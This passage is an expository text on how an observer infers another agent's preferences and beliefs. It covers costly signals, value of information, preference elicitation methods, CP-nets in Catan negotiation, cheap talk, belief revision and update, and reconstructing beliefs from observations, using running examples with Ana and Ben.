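In equilibrium, when Ben prefers a, he pretends to prefer c three times in five. When Ana sees him order c, the chance that he prefers a is 0.3/0.8, or 3/8. Charging $8 then earns her $3 on average, the same as charging $3, so she is willing to do either. If she charges $3 two times in five, pretending saves Ben $2 on average, which is what it costs him.

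Ben's order of c therefore lowers the probability that he prefers a only slightly, from 1/2 to 3/8. The probability would fall to 1/6 in our example of an honest mistake, and to zero if he were honest and well informed. If pretending cost him more than $5, he would never do it, and Ana could take his order at face value again. An observer should therefore give more weight to choices that would be expensive to fake, and to choices made when the other agent has nothing to gain from her opinion.

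Davis and colleagues make a similar point about kindness, although the choosers in their experiments had no way to manipulate anyone. Someone who helps a friend move house may only want to look helpful in front of mutual friends. A subway rider who offers a seat to a pregnant passenger may also want the other passengers to think well of them. A rider who leaves the seat empty for her seems less concerned with reputation, so this less noticeable act can be better evidence that the rider cares.

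## Learning from questions, offers and conversation

Ana can learn about Ben's preferences before he orders by asking him what he likes, listening to what he says to other people, or making him an offer and seeing how he responds. Questions take time and patience, so she should choose them carefully. We assume at first that Ben answers truthfully, and later consider why he might not.

### What a question is worth

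Ana is buying the wine again, and she thinks Ben is equally likely to order a or c. If she doesn't ask him, her best plan is to prepare for a, which is worth 6 on average. If she asks him "a or c?", she can buy the right bottle either way and get 10 if he says a or 8 if he says c. That is 9 on average, so the question is worth 3.

This gain is the question's *value of information*. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, analysts usually measure it in expected money when the person is risk-neutral. When attitudes to risk matter, some analysts measure the increase in expected utility, and others measure the most the person should pay for the answer.

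To compare this question with others, we treat Ben's six possible rankings as equally likely.

| Question | Answer that changes Ana's plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a or c? | c | 3 |
| a or d? | d | 1 |
| b or d? | d | 1/3 |
| b or c? | none | 0 |

Asking "b or c?" is worthless because Ana buys the same bottle whatever Ben says. If he says b, his ranking must be abcd, and she prepares for a as planned. If he says c, the chance that a is his favourite falls from 50 to 40 percent, which is still above the 37.5 percent at which she would switch bottles.

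Asking "a or d?" is worth 1, even though Ben will never order d. There is a one in six chance that he says d, which leaves only the ranking cdab, so Ana switches to the bottle for c and gets 8 instead of 2, a gain of 6. The value of "b or d?" is much less reliable. If Ben says d, two of the three remaining rankings have c on top, and Ana switches only because we count all three as equally likely.

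When Ana maximises expected value, an answer can't make her worse off on average, because she is free to ignore it. Asking can still lose her more value than the answer adds. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which treats questioning as a planning problem, points out that an observer can safely ignore preference information in such cases. If each question irritates Ben enough to reduce Ana's value by 2, the only question in the table worth asking is "a or c?".

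The question's value also depends on how reliable the answer is. If Ben's answer to "a or c?" is right nine times in ten, the question is worth 2.2. If it is right less than 62.5 percent of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the chance of a stays above 37.5 percent even after he says c.

Two questions can be worth asking together when neither is worth asking alone. Suppose Ana wants to give Ben a jumper, which comes in two colours and two sizes. The jumper is worth 1 to him if both are right and 0 otherwise, and a gift voucher is worth 0.6. If she learns only his size or only his favourite colour, the jumper still has an even chance of being wrong, so she buys the voucher. If she learns both, she buys the right jumper, which is worth 0.4 more to him than the voucher. Finding the best sequence of questions takes far more computation than finding the best single question, so most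 methods look only one question ahead.

### Knowing when to stop asking

An observer rarely needs a complete ranking to make a good decision. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that stops asking questions when more answers would make little difference. It starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from people who faced the same decision earlier, and finds the plan with the highest expected utility. It then estimates how much utility the user would lose on average by following that plan instead of the one that is best for them. If the expected loss is above a threshold, the program asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats these steps.

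Each question offers a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The program can choose any odds for the gamble, but it needs to consider only a limited number of them. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable odds to ask about are always at a point where two plans are equally good.

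They tested the program on decisions about prenatal testing, using a model with 108 outcomes and the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. With a loose threshold, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. In the worst case it asked 16. The program took the answers from the women's recorded utilities instead of asking them directly, and real answers would contain more mistakes. But the odds in the questions were usually well away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent, and people answer such questions more reliably.

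#### Asking questions to reduce regret

Ana may have no data on people like Ben from which to estimate probabilities. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, showed how she can use regret instead:

1. Provisionally choose the minimax-regret action, allowing for every utility function that fits the answers so far.
2. If its largest regret is within your tolerance, stop and take the action.
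3. Otherwise, ask the question that seems likely to lower it most, discard the utility functions that contradict the answer, and return to the first step.

Suppose Ana is ordering for Ben from the three dishes he scored earlier for taste and lightness: a rich one (10 and 0), a light one (0 and 10) and a compromise (4 and 4). She still doesn't know w, the weight he gives to taste. If she orders the rich dish and Ben cares only about lightness, her regret is 10. It is also 10 if she orders the light dish and he cares only about taste. The compromise can't be more than 6 worse than the best dish, so she provisionally chooses it, although Ben would never order it for himself.

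Ana still has to choose what to ask Ben. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, suggest asking the user to compare the provisional choice with the option that would make the observer regret it most. Here that could be the rich dish, so Ana asks Ben whether he prefers it to the compromise. If he says no, w is at most 0.4, the light dish is certainly his favourite, and her regret falls to zero. If he says yes, w is at least 0.4, and she switches to the rich dish, which can be at most 2 worse than the light one. If she can tolerate a regret of 2, she stops without knowing which of the two he prefers. If not, she asks him to compare them and chooses the one he prefers.

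Ana could have settled it with one question at the start, "rich or light?" The rule didn't produce this question because it is based only on the provisional choice and its strongest rival. It is a shortcut that usually produces good questions but doesn't guarantee the best one.

Wang and Boutilier compared three ways of choosing questions in a simulated auction for three goods, with 27 possible combinations of bids, and utilities between 0 and 1. One rule judged each question by its less helpful answer. It always stopped making progress within five questions, when the guaranteed upper limit on regret averaged 0.8, because every remaining question had at least one answer that wouldn't lower that limit. Ana would have the same problem with the wine if she could ask only "a or d?". The answer d would reduce her largest regret from 6 to 0, but the answer a would leave it at 6, so under this rule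 she wouldn't ask.

Another rule averaged the improvement over both answers. It often got stuck too, because it chose questions whose helpful answer was impossible. The most successful rule weighted each answer by its probability, assuming that all utility functions were equally likely. After 20 questions, it guaranteed an average regret below 0.1, and the actual regret was close to zero. The guarantee holds even if the assumed probabilities are wrong, because they affect only the choice of questions.

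The method also works on much larger problems. Boutilier and colleagues simulated 45 customers choosing a rental car, with 150 unknown numbers in each customer's utility function. They asked about the cars that determined the current regret. This reduced the largest regret from 18 percent of the best car's utility to under 2 percent after 80 questions, and to almost zero after 160. Always asking about the most uncertain number did much worse, because it wasted questions on cars that didn't exist. Eighty questions are too many for renting a car for a weekend but may be reasonable for buying a house or a company's computer system.

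#### Real answers and recent methods

The simulated customers never made a mistake. If a real customer gives one wrong answer, the program may discard the true utility function, and later answers may leave no function that fits. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier regret-based method for this weakness and for being too slow for live conversation. Its own method allows for mistakes with a two-option version of the logit rule, and looks for the utility function that makes people's answers most probable.

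In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested their method by asking people to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts, such as more years of life per heart or fewer deaths on the waiting list. The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of six such results. It first asks up to 30 questions, each of which cuts through the middle of the set of weights that fit the person's answers so far. It then discards the candidates that can't be right from a long list. In simulations, it needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method to reach the same accuracy.

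The 26 participants who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The program then correctly predicted 75.8 percent of their answers to ten new questions each, or 80 percent excluding answers of "too close to call". The study excluded people who gave up, which they did after about eight questions on average. The results therefore describe people willing to finish a long series of questions about heart transplants, and others may be less consistent.

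The number of questions needed can grow quickly with the number of features. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025) handles options with more than a hundred features by assuming that each person cares about only a few. Its program shows the user some real options, described by a few features at a time. The user picks one or says that none of those features matters, which can rule out several features at once. The program needed fewer than 30 rounds in its standard tests, while earlier methods often needed more than 1,000. In a survey of 30 people, over 80 percent considered at most five features when comparing cars, houses or basketball players. The method would work poorly for someone who cares a little about many features.

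Half of Zilberstein and colleagues' participants also explained their answers in words. Language models that read these explanations predicted at most 79.2 percent of the new answers, compared with 82.3 percent for the weighted sum. The difference is only four answers out of 130, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. Explanations may matter more to an observer who can't ask the other agent 40 carefully chosen questions.

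### Preferences revealed in conversation

Negotiators reveal preferences with every offer they make or refuse. Cadilhac and colleagues used these clues to predict trades in *The Settlers of Catan*, a board game in which players collect resources to build roads and towns. Players can't see all of each other's resources, and in the online version they negotiate by chat. The data came from ten games.

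Suppose a player asks whether anybody has sheep for wheat. She wants to receive sheep and, if she gets them, is willing to give wheat. A CP-net can record this with an arrow from receiving sheep to giving wheat. The CP-net remains partial because she hasn't said whether she would give wheat without getting sheep, so the table for wheat has no row for that case.

People labelled each remark as an offer, counteroffer, acceptance, refusal or something else, and marked which resources the speaker was or wasn't willing to give or receive. Cadilhac and colleagues then built a CP-net for each player using these rules:

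- **Offer:** Add what the speaker now wants to give or receive, and make it depend on the preferences the speaker has already expressed.
- **Counteroffer:** Do the same, but keep only those parts of the earlier offer that the speaker hasn't changed.
- **Acceptance:** Add the terms of the offer to the CP-net of the player who accepts.
- **Refusal:** Add the opposite of what the offer asked for. If this contradicts an earlier entry, replace the old entry.

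In one conversation, a player called Rainbow asks for clay. The other three players refuse, so each of their CP-nets now has a preference for not giving Rainbow clay. Rainbow then asks for ore. The program marks the request for clay as inactive and adds a preference for receiving ore. A player called Kittles agrees to give ore and asks for wheat in return, so her CP-net now has a preference for giving ore and, given that, a preference for receiving wheat. When Rainbow agrees, the program updates Rainbow's CP-net with a preference for giving wheat.

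To predict the result, the program finds each player's best outcome with the forward sweep. If two players' best outcomes are the same trade, it predicts that trade. Otherwise, it predicts that nobody will trade. Here it correctly predicts that Kittles will give Rainbow ore for wheat. There are 61 possible predictions in a four-player game. The player whose turn it is can trade with any of three others, giving one of five resources for one of the remaining four, which makes 60 possible trades, plus no trade.

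The test used 254 conversations, which led to 92 trades. Always predicting "no trade" would have been right 64.1 percent of the time. Cadilhac and colleagues compared their method with four simpler ones, all of which predict a trade only if someone explicitly accepts an offer. A prediction counted as correct only if it had the right players and resources.

| Method, using hand labels | Trades predicted correctly | Overall accuracy |
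|---|---|---|
| First offer | 24 of 92 | 68.0% |
| Last offer | 29 of 92 | 73.0% |
| Last offer or counteroffer | 39 of 92 | 77.7% |
| All offers merged, with newer terms replacing older ones | 64 of 92 | 87.5% |
| CP-nets | 75 of 92 | 91.8% |

The biggest improvements came from tracking how an offer changed during the conversation. CP-nets helped further because players sometimes trade without saying yes. In one example, Joel asks for sheep or wheat and offers clay or ore. Jon replies that he has a wheat for a clay, and they make the trade without another word. The four simpler methods miss this trade because neither player explicitly accepted an offer.

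The results were much weaker when a program had to label the raw text itself. CP-nets reached 73.4 percent, against 68.4 percent for the best of the simpler methods, and correctly predicted only 34 of the 92 trades. The main difficulty was working out who wanted to give what, which the program got right about two thirds of the time. A message such as "anyone wheat for clay?" can be an offer of wheat or a request for it, and readers often need the rest of the conversation to tell which.

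Even 91.8 percent doesn't mean that the CP-nets captured what the players privately wanted. The predictions came at the end of each conversation, when the players had often already agreed, and much of the task was therefore to identify the deal they had struck. The method also ignores quantities, so it can't distinguish a one-for-one trade from a one-for-three. It also assumes that players' statements are sincere, so if a player asks for clay to hide her need for ore, her CP-net will show a preference for clay.

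Catan players often reveal only part of what they want. In *Effects of Belief and Memory on Strategic Negotiation*, Guhe, Lascarides and colleagues (2013) report that 4.7 percent of human offers specified everything needed for a trade, while 34.8 percent named only the resource the speaker wanted. A player who says "I need clay" is partly asking who has clay and what they want for it.

### Why Ben might not tell the truth

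Ana can use Ben's answer against him as well as to help him. Earlier, when Ana owned the restaurant, she used Ben's lunch order to decide whether to charge him $3 or $8 for dish a the next day. Suppose she instead asks him whether he prefers a or c. If she would charge $3 after hearing "c", he will say "c" whatever he prefers, so she learns nothing and should charge $8. His order told her a little more because, if he preferred a, ordering c cost him $2, while saying "c" costs him nothing.

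Economists call costless, unverifiable statements *cheap talk*. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an employer who asks applicants how good they are. They will all say they are good, so the employer needs to see them do something that would be costly for a bad applicant.

Cheap talk works well when two people want the same thing. In the version of the wine problem where Ben also cares whether the wine matches his dish, he can tell Ana that he will order a. If she believes him, she prepares for a, and he then wants to order a whether he is devoted or flexible, so he has no reason to mislead her. A single sentence can therefore get them to the better equilibrium, which they might miss if each had to guess what the other was thinking.

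#### What survives a partial conflict

The usual case is somewhere in between, and Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much honest communication is possible there. In their model, a sender who knows a number sends a message to a receiver, who then acts on it. They proved that in equilibrium the sender reveals, in effect, only which of several ranges the number lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two people's preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist but repaired it, so the theorem stands.

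Suppose Ana is paying for Ben's birthday dinner. Only Ben knows how much a good dinner would cost him, and Ana considers every amount from $0 to $100 equally likely. She wants to give him exactly that cost, but he would like $10 more. Each person's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the difference between the amount she gives and the amount that person wants.

Ben can't credibly name an exact figure. If Ana took his figure at face value, he would add $10. If she subtracted $10 to correct for this, he would add $20, and so on. But he can credibly say whether the dinner costs more or less than $30. If he says "less", Ana gives him $15, the middle of that range, and if he says "more", she gives him $65. When the dinner costs exactly $30, he would like $40, which is $25 away from both amounts, so he doesn't mind which he gets. If it costs less, he prefers $15, and if it costs more,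 he prefers $65, so he has no reason to lie.

Each range has to be $40 wider than the one below it, which is four times the amount of the conflict, so there is room for only two ranges. If Ben wanted $2 extra, there would be room for five, with boundaries at $4, $16, $36 and $64. If he wanted $25 extra or more, nothing he said would be informative. Ana's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) is about $29 with no information, $18 with two ranges and $8 with five.

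This is the best they can hope for. There is always another equilibrium in which Ana ignores everything Ben says, so he has no reason to say anything informative. An observer should expect rough answers from someone whose interests differ slightly from hers, and she shouldn't give much weight to an unusually precise one.

#### Making the truth worthwhile

Ana can learn more from Ben if his answer determines what he gets. If she asks "a or c?" and serves him the dish he names, it is in his interest to answer truthfully. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a procedure in 1964 that applies the same idea to prices. Ana asks Ben for the most he would pay for dish a, then draws a price at random between $0 and $10. If the price is no higher than his answer, he buys the dish at that price. If the dish is worth $8 to him and he says $3, he may miss the chance to buy it for $5. If he says $10, he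 may have to pay $9. His best answer is $8, because his answer decides whether he buys but not what he pays. The second-price auction described earlier works for the same reason.

Getting honest answers costs Ana money too. If the dish is equally likely to be worth $8 or $3 to Ben, this procedure earns her an average of about $1.83, while charging $8 every time would earn her an average of $4. She might use the procedure on a few customers to find out what people like, but she wouldn't want to sell every dish that way.

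Another option is to ask for evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of research, started by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose Ben wants as much dinner money as he can get, but he can prove what his dinner costs by showing Ana the menu. If he shows her nothing, she might guess $50. Anyone whose dinner cost more than that would then show her the menu, so she should take silence to mean less than $50 and guess $25. But then anyone whose dinner cost more than $25 would show it too. The same reasoning repeats until only someone with nothing to gain from showing the menu stays silent. Ana learns almost everything, even though Ben's interests are much further from hers than before. This works only if she knows that he has the menu, since otherwise he may be silent because he has nothing to show.

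### How much it helps to know an opponent

*Opponent modelling* means estimating what another player wants, has or plans to do, and using that estimate to choose one's own moves. Guhe and colleagues measured its benefits in simulated games of Catan between computer players. In each condition, one modified player played 10,000 games against three copies of a standard player, so it would win 25 percent of them if the modification made no difference. The standard player made an offer only if it expected the offer to succeed, but when it was unsure, it assumed the offer would.

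| Modified player | Offers per game | Offers that succeeded | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees opponents' resources | 7.5 | 50% | 24.4% |
| Sees opponents' building plans | 13.8 | 26% | 24.3% |
| Sees both | 7.3 | 48% | 24.3% |
| Knows neither, offers anyway | 27.1 | 14% | 25.5% |
| Knows neither, assumes offers will fail | 0 | – | 16.2% |
| Never trades with other players | 0 | – | 12.7% |

Players who could see their opponents' resources needed only about half as many offers to make the same number of trades. About 50 percent of their offers succeeded, against 28 percent for their opponents, but these players didn't win more often. Seeing the opponents' building plans, which is closer to knowing their preferences, didn't raise the success rate of offers. A player who never traded with the others won only half as often as expected, so trading did matter.

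Guhe and colleagues suggest that the standard player had little to gain from seeing resources because it already tracked them well. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the player that knew nothing and made its favourite offers anyway did just as well. It faced no penalty for refused offers, so it kept asking until someone agreed, which is tiresome for human opponents but harmless in a simulation.

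Information seems to matter more when a player can't make unlimited offers. When a player with no knowledge of its opponents had its offers capped, it made 12.7 per game, slightly fewer than the standard players. Only 15 percent of its offers succeeded, against 29 percent for its opponents, and it won 20.3 percent of its games. A human negotiator who can make only a few offers before the other side loses patience is probably in a similar position. Players who revealed their resources or plans always did so truthfully, so the simulations show how much accurate information about an opponent helps, but not whether a negotiator could get it by asking.

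## Explaining an action that contradicts the prediction

Ana has recorded that Ben prefers a to c, so she expects him to order a. He orders c. If the kitchen still has a, there are four main explanations:

- Ana's record was wrong, and Ben has preferred c all along.
- Ben's beliefs have changed. He still prefers a, but someone has told him that the fish in it is old.
- Ben's tastes have changed. He used to prefer a and now prefers c.
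- Ben slipped. He wanted a but pointed to the wrong line on the menu.

Three further observations can help Ana distinguish these explanations, which she can't do from one order alone. She can check what Ben ordered in the past, when he was well informed. She can see what he orders next if nobody tells him anything new, and what he orders after the waiter convinces him that option a is available and as good as ever.

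| Explanation | Past orders | Next order without news | Next order after the waiter's assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | c | c | c |
| Changed beliefs | a | c | a |
| Changed tastes | a | c | c |
| Slip | a | a | a |

No two rows are the same, but in practice some of the observations may be missing or misleading. Ana may never have seen Ben choose between a and c before. If he was worried only about today's fish, he will choose a again tomorrow without any assurance, just as he would after a slip.

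Ana can predict Ben's next order before she knows which explanation is right. Suppose that before lunch she thought there was a 5 percent chance that her record was wrong, a 10 percent chance that a changed belief would put Ben off a, a 2 percent chance that his tastes had changed and a 3 percent chance of a slip. If only one of these can happen at a time, he had a 20 percent chance of ordering c. Now that he has ordered it, the four explanations have probabilities of 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent. There is a 65 percent chance that he still prefers a, so Ana shouldn't reverse her record yet. But he has an 85 percent chance of ordering c again if he hears nothing new, and a 35 percent chance if the waiter reassures him about a.

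If he orders c even after the assurance, the odds are five to two that the record was wrong rather than that his tastes changed. Both explanations predict that he will order c from now on, but they have different implications for Ana's other facts. If she misheard Ben about a and c, she may have misheard him about b and d too. If his tastes changed, some of those facts may be out of date, but she has no new reason to doubt how she collected them.

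### Revision and update

Ben's beliefs can change because he learns something new about the world as it already was, or because the world changes. Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) calls the first belief revision and the second *belief update*. For example, when an employee gets a 5 percent raise, changing the salary in a database is an update, because the old entry was correct until the raise. Correcting a mistyped salary is a revision.

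The same news can have different effects in the two cases. Suppose Ben knows only that the kitchen started the day with ingredients for either a or c, but not both. If the waiter says that c is available, Ben revises his beliefs by keeping only the state in which the kitchen started with c. He concludes that a is unavailable and orders c.

Suppose instead that the waiter says a delivery has just arrived, so c is available. Ben takes each state he thought possible and works out how the delivery would change it. If the kitchen started with a, it now has both dishes. If it started with c, it still has only c. So he doesn't know whether a is available, and since he prefers a, he should ask. Under the usual rules for revision, he would add "c is available" to his old beliefs and wrongly conclude that a is unavailable. This is one reason Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that update needs substantially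 different rules.

The distinction also affects how long the unexpected behavior will last. If the fish in option a went off this afternoon, Ben should return to that option when fresh fish arrives. If he is allergic to peanuts and has learned that option a always contained them, he will avoid it from now on.

An observer can't always tell which kind of change happened. If Ben sees other diners eating both a and c, he may conclude either that he was wrong about the morning's ingredients or that there has been a delivery. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) also finds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on several strong assumptions, which may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

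### How a new belief can reverse a wish

*From Belief Change to Preference Change* (Lang and van der Torre, 2008) describes someone who wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to eat it. It isn't obvious whether this person's preferences have changed. Lang and van der Torre answer this by separating the person's plausibility ordering of the possible states from their preference ordering.

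| State | Preference | Plausibility before | Plausibility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats, fish is fresh | best | high | low |
| Doesn't eat, fish is fresh | middle | high | low |
| Doesn't eat, fish is old | middle | low | high |
| Eats, fish is old | worst | low | high |

The person's preferences stay the same throughout. They would still rather eat fresh sushi than nothing, and would rather eat nothing than old sushi. But eating and not eating each cover two states, one with fresh sushi and one with old, and the person compares the most plausible state of each. At first, these are eating fresh sushi and leaving it on the plate, so the person prefers to eat. After the news, old sushi is more plausible, so the person compares eating it with leaving it and prefers not to eat.

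Decision theorists get the same result from probabilities and utilities. Suppose eating fresh sushi is worth 10, eating old sushi is worth −20 and not eating is worth 0. Eating has a positive expected value only if the probability that the fish is fresh is above two thirds. The news lowers that probability but doesn't change the utilities.

Whether the observer sees a change of preference depends on how she describes the options. If Ana writes down only that Ben prefers eating sushi to not eating it, the news about the fish will make her record wrong. If she includes the state of the fish, the record doesn't have to change, and she can predict both choices from it. Lang and van der Torre give the same analysis of someone who no longer wants to go for a walk once it starts to rain, except that the rain leads to an update instead of a revision.

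#### Comparing sets of states

The sushi example is simple because the equally plausible states of each kind are also equally good. Suppose instead that Ben trusts the fish but has no idea whether it is tuna or mackerel. He would rather eat tuna than nothing, and nothing rather than mackerel. Lang and van der Torre consider three ways to compare eating with not eating:

- In the *strong* comparison, eating is preferred if every plausible state in which he eats is better than every plausible state in which he doesn't.
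- In the *optimistic* comparison, only the best plausible state on each side counts.
- In the *pessimistic* comparison, only the worst plausible state on each side counts.

An optimistic Ben wants to eat because he might get tuna, and a pessimistic Ben doesn't because he might get mackerel. The strong comparison favours neither option. Ana can therefore know Ben's full ranking and all his beliefs and still predict wrongly, because she doesn't know how he compares sets of states. If Ben liked mackerel better than nothing, all three comparisons would favour eating.

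Lang and van der Torre then ask when a preference persists after new information. We would expect someone who wants something to still want it after learning that it will happen. This holds for all three comparisons if the person compares the most plausible states in which it happens with the most plausible states in which it doesn't, and if the news doesn't change the order of plausibility within either group. The news may still change how plausible the states in one group are relative to those in the other.

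To see why the second half of this condition matters, suppose Ben is deciding where to have dinner. He ranks the four possible states, from best to worst, as home with company, out with company, home alone and out alone. He expects to go out with friends. If he stays at home, he expects to be alone, and home with company is the least plausible state. He prefers to go out because he ranks out with company above home alone.

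Ben then learns that he will be going out. Some revision rules treat all the states that this news contradicts as equally implausible. Being at home with company then becomes as plausible as being at home alone, so an optimistic Ben now prefers to stay in. An orderly revision rule would avoid this odd reversal, because Ben would still expect to be alone if he stayed home.

The result also depends on looking at the most plausible states on each side. Boutilier's alternative definition considers only the most plausible states overall. Once Ben is sure that he is going out, he doesn't stay at home in any of these states, so there is nothing to compare with going out and his preference for it disappears.

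Ben's preferences can also change when he learns something he already believed, so an observer shouldn't assume that his choice will stay the same. Lang and van der Torre show that such news leaves his preferences unchanged if it never changes the plausibility ordering, but that condition isn't always reasonable. Suppose Ben believes that he will have company tonight, because he expects to go out. He then learns that he will have company wherever he eats. The news confirms what he believed, but it also changes what he expects from an evening at home, so he now prefers to stay in.

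The strong comparison gives more stable predictions. If Ben prefers eating in the strong sense, he will still prefer it after learning which fish it is, as long as he had considered that fish possible, because every remaining state in which he eats is still better than every remaining state in which he doesn't. Optimistic and pessimistic preferences can change with new information, and an optimistic Ben will no longer prefer eating when he learns that the fish is mackerel. These results give sufficient conditions for a preference to remain stable, but Lang and van der Torre leave open exactly which conditions are needed for a whole set of such properties.

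### Preferences held only as a means to a goal

Some preferences exist only because they serve a goal. Someone may prefer fish to meat because she wants to lower her cholesterol, although she likes meat just as much. If she stops believing that fish helps, she no longer has a reason to prefer it.

Cadilhac and colleagues give a rule for changing such preferences in a CP-net. Their example is the shopper we met earlier, who would rather drive than take the bus. When she learns something new, she normally reverses this preference if two conditions hold:

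1. Taking the bus makes it more likely that she will get to the shops than it would otherwise be.
2. Getting there by bus now has a higher expected utility than getting there by car.

With our earlier figures, shopping is worth 2 to her by car and 1 by bus. On a normal day, when she has a 95 percent chance of getting there by car and 90 percent by bus, she prefers to drive. Full car parks cut her chance by car to 20 percent, which makes the bus the better choice, so the second condition holds. If she is equally likely to take either, her overall chance of getting to the shops is 55 percent. Taking the bus raises it to 90 percent, so the first condition also holds, and the rule predicts she will switch to the bus.

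These figures use her chance of success given each way of travelling. The rule as Cadilhac and colleagues write it instead uses the probability that she both travels that way and gets to the shops. If Ana thinks the shopper drives nine times in ten, the bus scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09 and the car scores 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.36. The rule would then rank the car first mainly because she usually drives. It seems safer to use the chance of success given each action, as expected utility theory normally does.

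The rule applies only "normally" because a CP-net doesn't record how strong a preference is, or whether it is only a means to something else. A shopper who likes driving enough has no reason to switch even when the car parks are full. Ana can therefore learn from a failed prediction, because a shopper who drives into town knowing that the car parks are full probably values driving for its own sake.

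There is a larger problem once the car parks have emptied. The rule has replaced "car over bus" with "bus over car", so any utilities that fit the new CP-net must favour the bus. If we now give the bus 2 and the car 1, the bus is worth 1.8 on a normal day and driving is worth 0.95. The rule gives no reason to switch back, although the shopper's liking for driving never changed. For a temporary obstacle, Ana should keep the old preference and use the shopper's beliefs to work out which outcomes she can expect to reach. Cadilhac and colleagues also let an agent keep its CP-net and ignore outcomes it believes it can't achieve. Rewriting the preference makes more sense when the new belief is likely to last, for example because the town has closed its car parks for good.

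### Reconstructing what the other agent believed

To explain Ben's order by a change in his beliefs, Ana needs some idea of what he believed before and after the change. *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations* (Booth and Nittka, 2005) shows how to infer such beliefs from how someone responds to a series of statements.

The method assumes that an agent remembers every statement it has heard, in order, and has a *core belief* that it never gives up. To work out what the agent believes now, we start with the core belief and go through the statements from newest to oldest. We add each one that is consistent with what we have collected so far and skip the rest, so newer statements take priority over older ones.

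Suppose Ana hears the waiter tell Ben that the chef is away. Ben then says that a is off. She can reconstruct his earlier beliefs in three steps:

1. She first assumes that he has no core belief that matters here, so he accepts that the chef is away.
2. This alone doesn't imply that a is off. He must already have believed something that connects the two, and the weakest belief that would do is "if the chef is away, a is off".
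3. She checks the explanation by starting with the newest statement, "the chef is away", and adding the older one. Together they imply that a is off, as Ben said.

For longer conversations, the method turns each response into a conditional statement about what Ben would believe if he heard certain things. It then builds a list of earlier beliefs that satisfies all the conditionals, and adds to the core belief only if no list works with the current one. Booth and Nittka prove that, for a given core belief, the method assigns the agent as few beliefs as possible at the start, then as few as possible after the first statement, and so on.

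Ana can now explain Ben's surprising order of c and predict what he will do next. If the waiter says that the chef is here after all, Ben will no longer have a reason to think that a is off. If the waiter instead says it isn't true both that the chef is away and that a is off, Ben will still believe that the chef is away, because he heard that separately. He will conclude that a is available without the chef, so he should order it.

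Explaining other replies would require a core belief. If Ben replies to the waiter that the chef is here, he must be certain of it, perhaps because he has just seen her. But if Ben says the chef is here whenever the waiter says she is away, and away whenever the waiter says she is here, no consistent core belief fits, and the conversation has no explanation.

*Reconstructing an Agent’s Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs* (Booth and Nittka, 2008) extends the method to things the agent doesn't believe. Suppose Ben says that a is off after hearing that the chef is away. He then hears that another cook is standing in for her, and asks whether a is available. His question shows that he no longer believes it is off. Ana can infer that he had believed there was no stand-in. If he had had no opinion about this, he would have added the new fact to his beliefs and still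 thought a was off.

#### What the best explanation can get wrong

The best explanation makes as few assumptions as possible, but it may still be false. In our example, Ana inferred that Ben accepted the waiter's remark. He may instead have been certain that the chef was here, ignored the remark, and said that a was off because he knew it for some other reason. If the waiter now says that the chef is here after all, the best explanation predicts that Ben will stop believing that a is off, but if he had another reason, he will go on believing it and order c again.

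Nittka and Booth (2008), in *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, call a conclusion *safe* if it is true in every possible explanation. To test a conclusion, Ana adds its opposite to what she observed and runs the method again. If she still finds an explanation, the conclusion isn't safe. "Ben accepted that the chef is away" fails this test because it is false in the explanation we just gave. "Ben already believed that if the chef is away, a is off" passes because, even if Ben ignored the waiter, he must have believed that a was off.

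Few conclusions are this secure, and in some of Nittka and Booth's examples most of the predicted beliefs are wrong. The main difficulty is that an observer can almost never identify the core belief for certain. Predictions about what Ben will reject are more reliable. Because the method uses the weakest core belief that works, Ben would reject everything it predicts he will reject, though he may reject other things too.

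Even the safe conclusions depend on Ben being sincere, the world staying the same while he talks, and Ben revising his beliefs as the method describes. The basic version also assumes that Ana hears everything he hears. Suppose Ben agrees that the chef is away, hears that the special is on, and then says that the chef is here. If he heard nothing else, he must be certain that the special is on only when the chef is here. But if a friend messaged him in between to say the chef had arrived, he need not be certain of any such link. Nittka and Booth extend the method to observations with missing or partly unintelligible statements, which allow even more explanations.

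#### From beliefs to preferences

The method recovers only beliefs, and Nittka and Booth explicitly leave out goals and preferences. To infer Ben's preferences as well, Ana would need to observe his choices as well as his statements, and have a rule that links those choices to his beliefs and his ranking of outcomes. She would also have to assume that his ranking stayed the same during the conversation, or specify how it could change.

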